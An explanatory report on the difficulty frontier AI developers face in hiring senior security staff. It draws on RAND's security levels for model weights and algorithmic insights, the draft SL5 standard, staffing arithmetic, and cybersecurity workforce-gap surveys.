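# Why frontier AI developers struggle to hire senior security staff

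## What security staff at AI developers protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Like other large technology companies, they employ people to keep intruders out of their networks, offices and data centres. They also hold a few assets so valuable that a foreign government might spend years trying to steal them. Defending against a government requires different measures from defending against criminals. It also requires some different people, and the most experienced of them are hard to hire.

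### Model weights

A trained AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) studied the theft of weights in *Securing AI Model Weights*, and later work has adopted the study's terms.

RAND focused on the weights because they combine everything costly about a model: the data, the improvements in method and the computing. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs the model's architecture, which he may be able to infer from the weights, and enough computing to run the model, which RAND put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words). In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres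 and weights, Thiergart (2025) added that a thief can remove the safety training the developer applied before release.

Model weights have two properties that help defenders. They are large (terabytes, for the models RAND considered), so copying them out produces traffic that monitoring can catch. Most uses of a model also don't require direct access to the weights, so a developer can keep them on a few servers behind an interface that returns only the model's answers. Neither property helps if the developer has already published the weights.

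### Algorithmic insights

Security staff also protect the techniques behind a model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), defines algorithmic insights as the methods and design know-how that materially improve an AI system. These include new architectures, better ways to clean training data, techniques applied after a model's main training, and ways to make a finished model cheaper to run. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing a language model needed for a given level of performance.

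Someone who steals a model's weights has a working model immediately, while someone who steals a technique needs computing power, data and engineers to use it, but can then improve every model he trains. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make the model more useful. A rival who had obtained this method before its inventors published it would have gained a lasting advantage in building models.

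Insights are hard to contain because they have no single location. One training recipe can exist as code on a laptop, as a page of internal documentation and in its inventors' memories, so a spy can hack the laptop, steal the page or get a researcher talking. Valuable insights can also be very small. Participants in a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues said that the attention mechanism, the idea at the centre of the transformer architecture, is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call. Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on AI security, said algorithmic secrets are harder to protect than model weights, since some amount to a couple of lines of code. Weights are slower to steal because the files are large, but secrets this small lack that protection. Insights are also hard to contain because many engineers need to know a technique in order to apply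 it.

The threat therefore shifts towards people, and the twenty experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted in 2025 consistently ranked human intelligence as the greatest danger. This includes spies who recruit, coax or pressure staff, and staff who reveal information without noticing. Twenty people's judgement is weak evidence by itself, but the experts RAND interviewed for the 2024 study also generally agreed that insiders were a significant source of risk.

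### RAND's attackers and security levels

For that earlier study, RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its breakdown, or 31 according to its conclusion. Eight were senior security staff at frontier AI companies. With the experts' help, RAND compiled 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. These fall into nine categories and include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, tampering with supplies, wiretapping, bribery, extortion and armed break-ins.

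The experts then rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND assigned each countermeasure to the lowest security level whose attacker class scored above 1, then adjusted the assignments in further rounds of consultation. The scores are a rough centre of expert opinion rather than a measurement, so the security levels also rest on judgement.

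RAND sorts attackers into five classes, called operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each security level (SL1 to SL5) is meant to defend against the class with the same number.

| Attacker class | Rough size of one operation | What the matching level means |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 will probably stop hobbyists and hackers who attack at random. |
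| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 will probably stop most professionals who make a moderate effort or have no particular target. |
| OC3: criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with legitimate access | SL3 will probably stop organised criminals, industrial spies and disgruntled staff. |
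| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with a state's resources | SL4 will probably stop most of the routine operations of capable intelligence agencies. |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | SL5 might stop most of the handful of operations that those states care about most. |

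The last row uses a weaker verb because RAND describes SL1 to SL4 as systems that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to do so.

### Where criminals end and states begin

The important break in this scale is between SL3 and SL4. An OC4 operation has ten times the people and budget of an OC3 operation, but more importantly, it has legal cover, access to intercepted communications, and infrastructure that the state built for other purposes. Eight of the 38 attack vectors are probably infeasible for every class up to OC3 and feasible for OC4 or OC5. The leading countries can each run more than a hundred such routine state operations a year.

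A state can also attack one more target for far less than the price of the software flaws it exploits, RAND points out, because it has typically paid for them already and uses them many times. Flaws unknown to the software's maker are called zero-days, because the maker has had no days to fix them. A defender therefore can't assume he is safe just because a break-in would require, say, a $500,000 zero-day in the Chrome browser.

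At SL3 the defender already has to assume that the attacker is inside or has a zero-day. The defender therefore limits how many people can reach the weights, hardens the interfaces they use, runs an insider-threat programme and maintains two independent layers of security, so that a single failure does not expose the weights. Much of this would be familiar to security staff at any well-run company.

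SL4 requires four layers of security, and at critical points the defender must not trust any ordinary software or general-purpose hardware. Hardware must limit how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The security team needs people who have dealt with intelligence agencies, and the authority to insist on security measures that other departments find inconvenient.

SL5 doubles the layers again, to eight. Unless a model is in production use, its weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive classified information. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from the national security community. Securing the data centres that run models may be closer to a solution. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* argues that organisations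 can already build highly secure ones with proven technology, if they accept limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access.

To protect insights, the upper security levels restrict employees' personal lives more. The fourth-level measures that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list include strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report relationships. Their fifth-level measures include employing staff with security clearances and housing them on site. These restrictions are needed partly because, at these levels, an intelligence service may have planted the insider. Such a person is difficult to detect, so the fourth level relies on cryptographic barriers that limit each employee to one area of research.

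How much of this a developer needs is disputed. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and differed over details at SL3. On SL4 and SL5, their opinions ranged from the view that the SL3 measures would suffice against every attacker to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The case for hiring people with experience of state attackers rests on these upper levels, where the experts disagreed most.

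### What a security department does

RAND stresses that attack categories are often independent paths to the same place. Excellent software defences do not compensate for an employee who takes a bribe, or for a forgotten second copy of the weights. A security department therefore has to cover several trades that have little to do with one another:

- Infrastructure security covers the cloud accounts, networks and computing clusters on which models train and run.
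- Identity and access work settles which people and which programs can reach what, and looks after the keys and credentials that prove who they are.
- Software and supply-chain security means reviewing code, fixing vulnerabilities and making sure that nobody has tampered with outside components.
- Hardware security concerns chips, firmware (the low-level software built into devices) and proof that a machine is running what its owner thinks it is running.
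- Detection and response teams look for signs of intrusion, investigate them and throw the intruder out.
- Insider-threat investigators look into employees who may be stealing, leaking or sabotaging, willingly or under pressure.
- Counter-intelligence staff try to detect and stop spying, including attempts to recruit or coerce colleagues.
- Physical security staff guard buildings, control entry and search for hidden devices.

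Anthropic's recruitment pages support most of this list, though only for that developer. *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) lists identity and secrets management, developer security and supply chain, infrastructure security, and secure frameworks (shared code that makes the safe way of building something the default). A separate listing for an application-security role adds design reviews and a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. The incident-response role covers everything Anthropic might face "from external attacks to insider threats".

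Security staff also deal with threats that involve people. Anthropic's *Insider Risk Investigator, Technical & Human Intelligence* interviews employees, analyses logs and watches for outsiders who target staff. Experience of counter-intelligence investigations and of how state attackers operate is helpful but not required, which suggests that the company treats counter-intelligence as part of insider risk, at least in this role.

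Hardware security is less well documented. A candidate guide presented as Anthropic's describes teams for hardware and operating-system security. Its wording closely matches the company's job listings, but it is hosted on an outside site and its origin is unconfirmed, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic organises the work. RAND's benchmarks are a better source on physical security. They call for guarded data centres from SL2 and regular sweeps for unauthorised devices from SL3.

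### Who counts as senior

Senior security staff are people who can design or lead a defence without supervision, whether as engineers, investigators or managers. Job titles and years of experience are only a rough guide to that ability. Anthropic asks for at least eight years' experience for both the risk-engineering and insider-risk investigator posts. It expects the engineer to have led work on complex risks independently and to work "with minimal oversight", and the investigator to be able to handle sensitive cases alone.

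Anthropic's *Senior Software Security Engineer* gives a much wider range of experience, 5 to 15 years or more, and includes mentoring and leading projects across teams. A later listing for the same team (Anthropic, 2026), reposted in September by the investor Index Ventures, sets a minimum of five years and requires people to contribute to cloud security controls and see their own fixes through. Someone could meet that description without ever having led a defence. Counting everyone with five years' experience as senior would therefore make the candidate pool look much larger than it is.

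### What counts as a shortage

In economics, a labour shortage exists when, at the going pay *w*, the number of people employers are willing and able to hire, D(*w*), is greater than the number of qualified people willing to take the jobs, S(*w*). Employers use the word more loosely, often for any situation in which they would like more staff than they have. Normally, employers respond to a shortage by raising their offers, more candidates come forward, some employers give up, and the gap closes. The gap can last for years if pay is slow to adjust or the skill takes a long time to acquire.

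Suppose a developer has the budget for ten counter-intelligence investigators and offers what comparable employers pay, but has hired only four after a year of trying. The six empty posts are a shortage. Now suppose it has the budget for four and has hired four, but an outside adviser thinks it needs ten. The other six are an unfunded need, and D(*w*) doesn't include them because the developer isn't offering those jobs. Having more willing candidates wouldn't fill them.

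RAND's security levels describe what a company would probably need to stop a given attacker, and RAND says explicitly that they do not settle which level a company should reach. Falling short of a level on its own does not show a hiring shortage. A developer with far fewer people than SL4 seems to require may be struggling to hire, or it may never have opened the posts.

In a skills mismatch, employers have the budget and enough applicants, but the applicants have the wrong experience. For example, two hundred people might apply for ten posts, nearly all of them having spent their careers on fraud rather than espionage. Whether this counts as a mismatch or a shortage depends on how narrowly the occupation is defined, since there are plenty of investigators but too few who have worked against foreign intelligence services. Higher pay can attract these specialists from other employers fairly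 quickly, but producing more of them takes years of training and practice.

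## The staff that each protection level calls for

RAND's study of model weights states how large a security team most of its levels need. At SL1, one person may be enough. At SL2, a qualified team, in-house or external, must be on call day and night. SL3 requires at least two dozen people or 5 per cent of the company's headcount, whichever is larger. At least one of them must have hands-on experience of hacking at the level of a capable state, in attack or defence. SL4 requires about 100 people or more, including at least ten with that experience, covering both attack and defence. The overview of SL5 gives no team size, but SL5 includes every measure of the lower levels, so the SL4 figures are its minimum.

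RAND doesn't break these numbers down by trade or show a calculation for them, and it offers the whole benchmark as a guide for security teams, not a standard. Five per cent of headcount passes two dozen at 480 employees and reaches 100 at 2,000, so a developer with 4,000 employees would need 200 security staff for SL3. The SL4 minimum of 100 would then add nobody, although RAND presents it as an increase. RAND was probably thinking of smaller companies. For a large developer, moving from SL3 to SL4 changes the kind of staff needed more than the number. SL4 requires ten people with experience of state operations, compared with one for SL3, plus "a significant number" of top experts who can find new zero-days with worldwide impact.

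### What the measures need people to do

Insider-threat work grows with the number of people who can reach the weights. At SL3 the developer runs background checks on all employees, and every six months it screens those with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code against the weights with limited output, at most 50 work with them directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 copy them. A developer with 100 people in the first group would have to run at least 200 screenings a year. Staff also have to follow up colleagues' reports of worrying behaviour. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40 per cent of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed such behaviour before the arrest.

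SL4 has two insider-threat programmes. One covers everyone with access to internal systems and resembles those that US agencies run for classified information. The other covers people with direct access to the weights and is closer to the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who handle nuclear weapons. RAND adds occasional integrity tests and, if possible, support from counter-intelligence agencies. A former counter-intelligence officer would be far more useful at SL4 than at SL3. SL5 adds personal protection for executives and for staff who handle sensitive material.

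A red team attacks a system to find its weak points before real attackers do. At SL3 the in-house team does this continuously, and the developer also hires an elite outside team. It shows that team the design and the code, and gives it employee credentials so that it can act as a rogue insider. RAND suggests people from groups such as Google's Project Zero, which hunts for zero-days. At SL4 the outside team needs a proven record against capable foreign intelligence services, and testers also start from the server that holds the weights and try to get data out. A developer can hire fewer people by contracting out much of this work, but it still needs someone in-house who understands the findings well enough to act on them.

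The staff needed for monitoring depend on how much the system flags. SL3 combines automatic detection with manual checks on a sample of the traffic to and from the weights, and a security reviewer must approve each sensitive action before it goes ahead. At SL4, any communication that doesn't match a small set of understood behaviours raises an alert, and someone has to investigate it. Changes to the code that controls access to the weights must wait at least 24 hours, so that several people can see and block them. Analysts can probably handle most of the alerts, but a senior person should decide which behaviour counts as understood.

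The type of hardware and supply-chain work differs by level. At SL3 it is largely careful purchasing. Staff keep an inventory of all software, choose hardware suppliers with a clean record, and check that any supplier whose people or code could reach sensitive material is about as secure as the developer.

SL4 instead needs engineers who can audit the hardware's source code, use chips that can't run arbitrary code to build the connections to the weights, and review every application before it may run. RAND names network cards and graphics processors as a particularly large gap in source code audits. It expects popular machine-learning platforms to fail the application review because they depend on so much other software, so the developer would have to secure them with great effort or write its own. SL5 also requires formal verification, which means proving mathematically that key hardware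 components work as designed. RAND expects production models at this level to run inside a type of tamper-proof device that, as far as it knew in 2024, nobody had built. Few ordinary security departments employ anyone who could design one.

Guarding takes many people, but few of them are senior. At SL3, locked doors can replace guards, and a high-end security firm can do the work, including frequent sweeps for intruders (hourly, in RAND's example). At SL4, guards and digital systems watch every route at all times, so that even two colluding people can't reach the weights without further approval. SL5 requires several armed guards around the clock, someone to accompany everyone who works on the system, and frequent inspections of each device for drill holes and swapped cables.

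An isolated network also requires staff to do by hand what the connection did before. At SL5, several people must approve anything that leaves the network, including paper documents, and no more than 50 gigabytes may leave in a month. If a critical system fails, engineers may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, so the site needs people who can repair it with what is already inside.

### The SL5 Standard

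In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) turned the top level into draft requirements. They wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, whose technical track includes about 100 specialists from developers, government and data-centre companies. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to, so the draft concentrates on measures that take years to arrange. The Institute for Security and Technology says in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that without such an effort, SL5 will probably not be ready by the time AI systems automate AI research.

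Six months is little time to recruit and vet specialists and build them into a team. A developer that wants the option would have to hire its core staff before it knows whether it will need them.

The draft has five streams. Four of them mainly need engineers, guards and reviewers:

- The network stream cuts the whole research network off from the outside world and puts the weights in inner enclaves. Large transfers between enclaves go on encrypted physical media, which staff must prepare and move.
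- The physical stream uses the US intelligence community's building rules for rooms that hold its most sensitive secrets. Someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes where material lies in the open, or within 15 where staff have locked it away.
- The machine stream covers the chips that train and run models, which must protect the weights even from the computers they sit in. Chip makers have to design this in before they finalise a chip, so a developer needs hardware-security engineers at the table years before it reaches SL5.
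- The supply-chain stream treats training data as a supply that an enemy can poison. People must review the data that automatic filters quarantine, or at least a sample of it. Nobody can yet detect planted content reliably, so the stream needs researchers as well as reviewers.

The personnel stream probably raises headcount the most. It assigns every position one of five sensitivity levels based on the position's access to the models and to critical infrastructure. Only people at the top level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including vendors' technicians and staff at the second-highest level, needs a top-level escort for the whole visit. At least one top-level custodian must also take part in approving any operation on the weights.

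Vetting adds to the workload. Every employee fills in a disclosure form modelled on the US government's clearance questionnaire, and for the upper two levels investigators also interview candidates and their referees. At the top level, Thiergart and colleagues would combine intensive monitoring with repeat screening every 13 months, which is less than half as often as RAND would rescreen people with access at SL3. They leave open whether a private company can vet people well enough for SL5. Just Security reported that a US presidential memorandum of June 2026 listed help with personnel vetting among the ways to support willing AI companies.

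These rules specify who must be present, but the developer has to work out how many staff that takes. Trial runs may give a better idea of the number. Thiergart's team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to her profile at MATS, a research training programme.

### Dividing up what people know

Protecting techniques takes a different kind of work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation their central principle: dividing information, people and systems so that few employees know the whole of anything valuable. They define five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) that supplement the levels for weights. A developer could reasonably protect its weights at the fourth level and its insights only at the second if it thinks spies are more likely to target the weights. The compartments get stricter from ISL2 upwards, and ISL3 adds formal data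 classification, an insider-threat programme and a divided network.

Someone has to assign each document and researcher to a compartment and update the assignments as projects change. That person has to be able to recognise a valuable technique, which a career in intelligence doesn't teach. Strict compartments probably also require more security staff. An investigator who can look into every compartment is an obvious target for recruitment by a spy, so a developer that applied compartments consistently would divide its security staff too. Each group would need its own cover for nights and holidays.

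Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL4 and ISL5 to hurt productivity more than the matching levels for weights, because the restrictions apply to conversations and daily habits as well as to servers. They advise developers that might one day need these levels to start planning their personnel-security programmes now.

### Moving some of the work to government

Some of these people could work for the government instead. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, first author of RAND's study of model weights, proposed a US government programme lasting two or three years. It would cover hardware, software, personnel, facilities and shared security operations. He gives no staff numbers, but he expects full-scale secure data centres to cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own these and run them in partnership with companies.

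The National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA would test the most important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and deception of staff. Nevo argues that commercial testers can't replicate these techniques. Personnel would train in small pilot data centres before full-scale construction starts. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would develop verification tools that organisations can use without their own specialists. CISA, the US civilian cyber-defence agency, would help design screening for staff with sensitive access.

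Under this plan a developer would need fewer red-teamers who can imitate a state attacker and fewer experts in formal verification. It would still need senior engineers to quickly fix what the quarterly attacks uncover, since Nevo wants rapid repair of critical weaknesses to be mandatory. The plan might not reduce the total demand for experienced people, because the agencies would have to staff the exercises.

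### From posts to people

RAND's team sizes leave out how the work divides into shifts, but simple arithmetic fills part of the gap. A week has 168 hours. Suppose each employee is contracted for *h* hours a week and spends a fraction *a* of them at the post, with the rest going on holiday, sickness and training. One post staffed around the clock then needs

168 / (*h* × *a*) people.

With a 40-hour week and 85 per cent availability, that is 168 / 34, or about five people.

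The table applies this to a hypothetical developer with two secure sites and one monitoring team that serves both. The requirements for several armed guards and for two vetted people in the protected rooms come from the top protection level. The other posts are assumptions, so the total is illustrative, not an estimate for any real company.

| Post, staffed at all hours | Posts | People |
|---|---|---|
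| Armed guards, two at each site | 4 | 20 |
| Entry and alarm control, one at each site | 2 | 10 |
| Vetted custodians in the protected rooms, two at each site | 4 | 20 |
| Monitoring analysts, shared | 2 | 10 |
| Senior incident responder, shared | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 13 | 65 |

A third site would add 25 people, while the monitoring team could stay the same size. If availability fell to 75 per cent, the total would rise to about 73. The number of custodians is the most uncertain estimate. The two-person rule may apply only while someone is inside, in which case the developer could leave the rooms locked and empty outside a 50-hour working week. Each site would then need three custodians instead of ten, and the total would drop to 51.

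RAND doesn't say whether its 100 security staff include guards and custodians. If they do, the 65 guards and custodians would make up nearly two-thirds of the total, leaving only the remainder for roles such as designing defences. RAND also explicitly allows an outside firm to do the guarding at SL3. Two developers with identical protection could therefore report very different security headcounts.

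Only the five incident responders in the table need to be senior. Guards and custodians need vetting and training, but they don't have to design or lead a defence. Most senior work happens in the daytime, and the number of people it requires depends on how many trades the developer has to cover. As another illustration, a developer that wanted two senior people in each of a security department's eight trades, so that one could be away, would need 16, or 21 with the responders. If the ten people with state experience whom RAND wants at SL4 all came from this group, they would make up about half of it. A developer could therefore fill most of its posts and still have too few of the people who matter most in defending against a state.

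### What the experts' disagreement means for hiring

These numbers depend on whether the upper levels are worth building. A developer that agrees with the experts who believe SL3 protects against every attacker needs a competent security department of ordinary size and one person with firsthand knowledge of state operations, so a shortage of such people would hardly affect it. If frontier developers are already at roughly SL3, as the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates, they have done most of the hiring this view requires.

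If the pessimists are right and even SL5 can't hinder a top-priority state operation, its armed guards, custodians and chip designers would be poor value. The developer might do better to hire people who can detect a theft quickly and limit the damage. But the pessimists don't think routine state operations are unstoppable, so a developer that gave up on SL5 might still need SL4's ten experienced people to defeat those.

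The experts also disagreed about how many employees should have access to the weights. Some considered the weights insecure if more than a few dozen people had access, while others thought limiting access that much was unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. At RAND's rate of two screenings per person a year, 20 people with access require 40 screenings a year and 400 require 800. A tight limit therefore reduces the number of investigators needed, but it makes researchers' work slower and less convenient. At SL4 and SL5, the most controversial measures were those that most reduced productivity and collaboration.

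The experts agreed more easily on which measures belong at a level than on which of them contribute most to security. A developer that can find only three senior people this year therefore has no agreed order in which to hire them. The experts did overwhelmingly agree on prioritizing modern, well-built security infrastructure and confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect the weights while a model is running. Both require infrastructure and hardware engineers, most of whom would not need experience countering state attackers.

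## The general cybersecurity workforce gap and what it explains

Most of the infrastructure and hardware engineers a developer needs come from the ordinary market for security staff. The best-known claim about that market, that it lacks millions of people, comes from ISC2, an association that certifies security professionals and surveys the profession every year. Until 2024, ISC2 published an estimate of the global workforce gap, the difference between the number of security workers organisations say they need and the number that exist. Its last estimate was 4.8 million.

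### How ISC2 estimated the gap

Nobody keeps a global count of security workers, so ISC2 had to estimate the existing workforce first. ISC2's *Global Cybersecurity Workforce Prepares for an AI-Driven World* (2024) describes the method, which starts with the United States because it has the best data. ISC2 took survey answers about how many security staff organisations employ and scaled them up using official counts of US businesses of each size. It also adjusted outside estimates, such as the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' figure for security analysts, and projected its own earlier estimates forward. It then used the US estimate as the baseline for other countries, most of which have no reliable figures of their own.

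For the gap, ISC2 added what its respondents said about shortages in their teams. The calculation was

gap = (*N* − *W*) − (*E* − *L*),

where *N* is the number of security workers organisations would like to have over the next 12 months, *W* is the current workforce, *E* is the number of people who will enter the field in that time and *L* is the number who will leave it. Suppose organisations in a small country want 1,200 security workers and have 1,000. If 90 people enter the field and 40 leave, the gap is 200 − 50, or 150.

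ISC2 estimated the 2024 cybersecurity workforce at 5,468,173 people and the gap at 4,763,963. The gap estimate includes China and India, but the workforce estimate omits them because ISC2 found no reliable sources for their workforces. The two figures therefore don't show that the world has little more than half the defenders it needs.

The seven-digit precision is also misleading. A year later, CyberSeek, a joint project of the certification body CompTIA, the labour-market firm Lightcast and a programme of the US standards agency NIST, made its own estimate of the global workforce. CompTIA's *CyberSeek expands cybersecurity workforce data coverage and enhances user experience* (2025) gives 4.97 million, with a range from 4.4 to 5.5 million, so the number of security workers is uncertain by about a million.

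Many of these workers spend only part of their working week on security. In ISC2's 2024 sample, only 19 per cent spent all of it on security, and about a third spent less than half. A network administrator who manages a firewall one day a week probably counts as one worker, just like a full-time incident responder.

### Stated need and funded jobs

The main objection to the gap is that *N* reflects the staff that organisations want, so the gap counts unfunded needs along with jobs that employers are trying to fill. ISC2 said that the gap was not an estimate of job openings and that an organisation's need stays the same whether or not it has the money to hire.

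The need for security staff can grow much faster than hiring, as it did in 2024. The gap grew by 19.1 per cent, or roughly 760,000 people, while the workforce grew by 0.1 per cent, or roughly 5,000. In the same survey, 37 per cent of respondents reported budget cuts in their security departments and 25 per cent reported layoffs. In North America, where most frontier developers are based, the security workforce shrank by 2.7 per cent.

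Layoffs can even widen the gap. If organisations in the small country dismiss 100 people and still say they need 1,200, the current workforce falls to 900 and the gap rises from 150 to 250. A hundred of the "missing" workers are then at home applying for jobs. (This assumes that ISC2 counts only people in work, as its phrase "active cybersecurity professionals" suggests.)

Job advertisements are closer to funded demand. CompTIA reported 514,359 US listings in the 12 months to April 2025 for security jobs and technical jobs that require a lot of security skill. That is a yearly total, so far fewer jobs were open on any one day, about 129,000 if the average listing stayed open for three months.

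CyberSeek also publishes a ratio of supply to demand, which was 74 per cent in 2025. The ratio probably counts filled jobs as well as vacancies, so it doesn't mean that nobody is available to fill a quarter of vacancies. WRAL TechWire described an earlier value, 69 per cent, as 69 workers for every 100 openings, and gave the shortfall as 466,225. At 69 per cent, that shortfall implies about 1.5 million jobs, more than twice the 663,434 listings that year.

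### Why ISC2 stopped publishing the figure

ISC2's *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (2025) contains no estimate of the global workforce gap. It was still the latest edition at the end of October 2026, when Poireault (2026) reported in *ISC2 Launches Cyber-AI Workforce Coalition to Address the Future of AI* on a new ISC2 coalition meant to map future careers in AI security.

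The 2025 study is based on an online survey of 16,029 people, a record for ISC2. A third of them were in the United States. Twenty per cent made final hiring decisions and 28 per cent had no influence on hiring, so some answers about why teams are understaffed come from people who don't see the applications.

Of these respondents, 59 per cent reported critical or significant skills shortages in their teams, up from 44 per cent in 2024. Thirty-three per cent said their organisation lacked the resources to staff its security team adequately, and 29 per cent said it couldn't afford people with the skills it needed. Thirty-six per cent reported budget cuts and 24 per cent reported layoffs, each down one percentage point from the year before.

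ISC2 also asked what caused the skills shortages, and allowed more than one answer. Thirty per cent of respondents said their organisation couldn't find people with the right skills, 29 per cent said it didn't have the budget to hire enough people, and 10 per cent said it had found suitable people who cost too much. Lack of money is at least as common an explanation as lack of candidates. It may be more common than the answers suggest, since an employer that pays badly will also have trouble finding people.

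ISC2 justified dropping the gap estimate by pointing to its 2024 and 2025 surveys, in which respondents ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. In a separate explanation, ISC2 (2025) argued that adding people who lack the right skills wouldn't necessarily help. ISC2 did not address the objection about funding in either place, though its own survey supports that objection.

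The training company SANS found the same shift in opinion. Its *The Evolving Cyber Workforce* (2026) asked 947 security managers and recruiters whether gaps in their current team's skills or being unable to hire enough people was the bigger problem. Sixty per cent chose skills gaps, up from 52 per cent a year earlier. Asked for the main obstacle to closing those gaps, 36 per cent named budgets, 21 per cent named lack of time and only 17 per cent named a lack of qualified candidates. In *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), SANS's research chief, Rob Lee, criticised the industry for talking about millions of unfilled jobs.

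Both organisations sell certification, and SANS sells courses, so they benefit from finding that existing staff need more skills, just as they benefited from a reported gap of millions. The evidence on money is harder to dismiss, because it also appears in a survey of 1,800 professionals by ISACA, another professional association. Information Age's *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink* reported that 39 per cent of respondents considered their security department somewhat underfunded and 16 per cent significantly so. In Europe, according to ITPro's *Rising threats and under-resourcing for cybersecurity is taking a toll* (2026), 56 per cent said they were understaffed and 55 per cent underfunded.

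### Beginners and senior staff

A gap of millions is also hard to reconcile with how much beginners struggle to get a first job. Will Markow, who runs the workforce consultancy FourOne Insights, offered an explanation in NIST's public webinar *Preparing Tomorrow’s Workforce* (2026). He said employers ask for so much education and experience that new workers can't get in, which later leaves too few people with experience. If he is right, these requirements cause both the surplus of beginners and the shortage of senior staff.

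The SANS survey has the most useful breakdown by seniority. Respondents named the level that was hardest to recruit and gave the average time between advertising a post and filling it.

| Level (years of experience) | Respondents who called it the hardest to recruit | Respondents who need six months or more to fill a post |
|---|---|---|
| Entry (0–2) | 4% | 10% |
| Junior (2–5) | 6% | 20% |
| Mid-level (5–10) | 23% | 33% |
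| Senior (10–15) | 22% | 55% |
| Expert (15 or more) | 27% | 52% |

Another 18 per cent found all levels equally hard. The last figure in the table understates the difficulty of expert hiring, because 23 per cent of respondents hadn't hired at that level. Among those who had, about 68 per cent needed six months or more to fill a post, compared with 62 per cent for senior posts and 11 per cent for entry-level ones.

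A long search may mean that the employer is offering too little or deciding slowly, rather than that candidates are scarce. Among these respondents, 46 per cent named salary as one of their biggest hiring challenges, 42 per cent named unqualified candidates and 31 per cent named a lengthy hiring process. Still, slow decisions alone are unlikely to explain the large difference between levels.

Vacancies are also concentrated at senior levels. An older CyberSeek breakdown, reported by ExecutiveGov, listed fewer than 9,000 US openings for entry-level specialists, almost 28,000 for mid-level analysts and more than 61,000 for advanced engineers. In the G7 countries, advertisements with a senior title grew by 65 per cent in the six months to March 2026, and those with a junior title by 5.9 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity job ads demanding AI skills double in a year*. Advertisements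 for all security jobs grew by 9.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, according to Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026).

The 65 per cent is less dramatic than it looks. Senior titles made up about 6.7 per cent of the advertisements and junior titles 0.7 per cent, so more than nine in ten carried neither. A post titled simply "security engineer" may require two years' experience or twelve. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* noted that the data come from a consortium of technology and recruitment companies, including Cisco, Google, Microsoft and Indeed. Several members sell the AI tools that the report recommends learning, which is a reason for caution about its advice, though less so about its count of job titles.

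Some evidence conflicts with this. In ISACA's survey, the share of respondents who consider previous security experience when assessing candidates fell from 73 per cent in 2024 to 62 per cent in 2026. Employers may be giving up on finding experienced people, or may care less about experience now that the tools are changing so quickly.

AI could worsen the shortage of senior staff over time. Many analysts learned the trade by sorting through alerts, which is among the first tasks that security departments automate. In the SANS survey, 32 per cent of respondents said AI was changing or reducing the work of security analysts, more than for any other role. SANS calls the damage to the supply of future experts an emerging hypothesis, which seems right, since people who can't get a first job in 2026 would not have become senior before the 2030s.

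### What the gap means for a well-funded employer

A frontier developer that wants 300 experienced security staff is looking for about one in 18,000 of the people in ISC2's workforce estimate. The estimated global shortage of four million more workers hardly affects that search, because most of the shortage consists of posts that other organisations haven't funded and so aren't competing to fill.

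The pool looks large even within a single specialty. In ISC2's 2024 sample, 3 per cent worked mainly on incident response and 2 per cent on security testing. If the whole workforce had the same mix, there would be about 164,000 incident responders and 109,000 testers. If only one responder in fifty were good enough to lead a defence and willing to move to a developer, that would still leave more than 3,000 people. The one in fifty is a guess, and the sample may not be representative, but the general gap is no reason to think a rich company would run out of competent incident responders to hire.

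Layoffs at other employers should make it easier for AI developers to hire security staff. In 2025, security layoffs were most common in the industries where a developer would look first. They were reported by 33 per cent of ISC2's respondents in cloud services and by 28 to 31 per cent of those in software and hardware companies. Only about 1 per cent of the sample worked in cloud services, so the 33 per cent figure is based on roughly 160 people. ISC2 also doesn't say how senior the people laid off were, and companies that cut their teams may well keep their best people.

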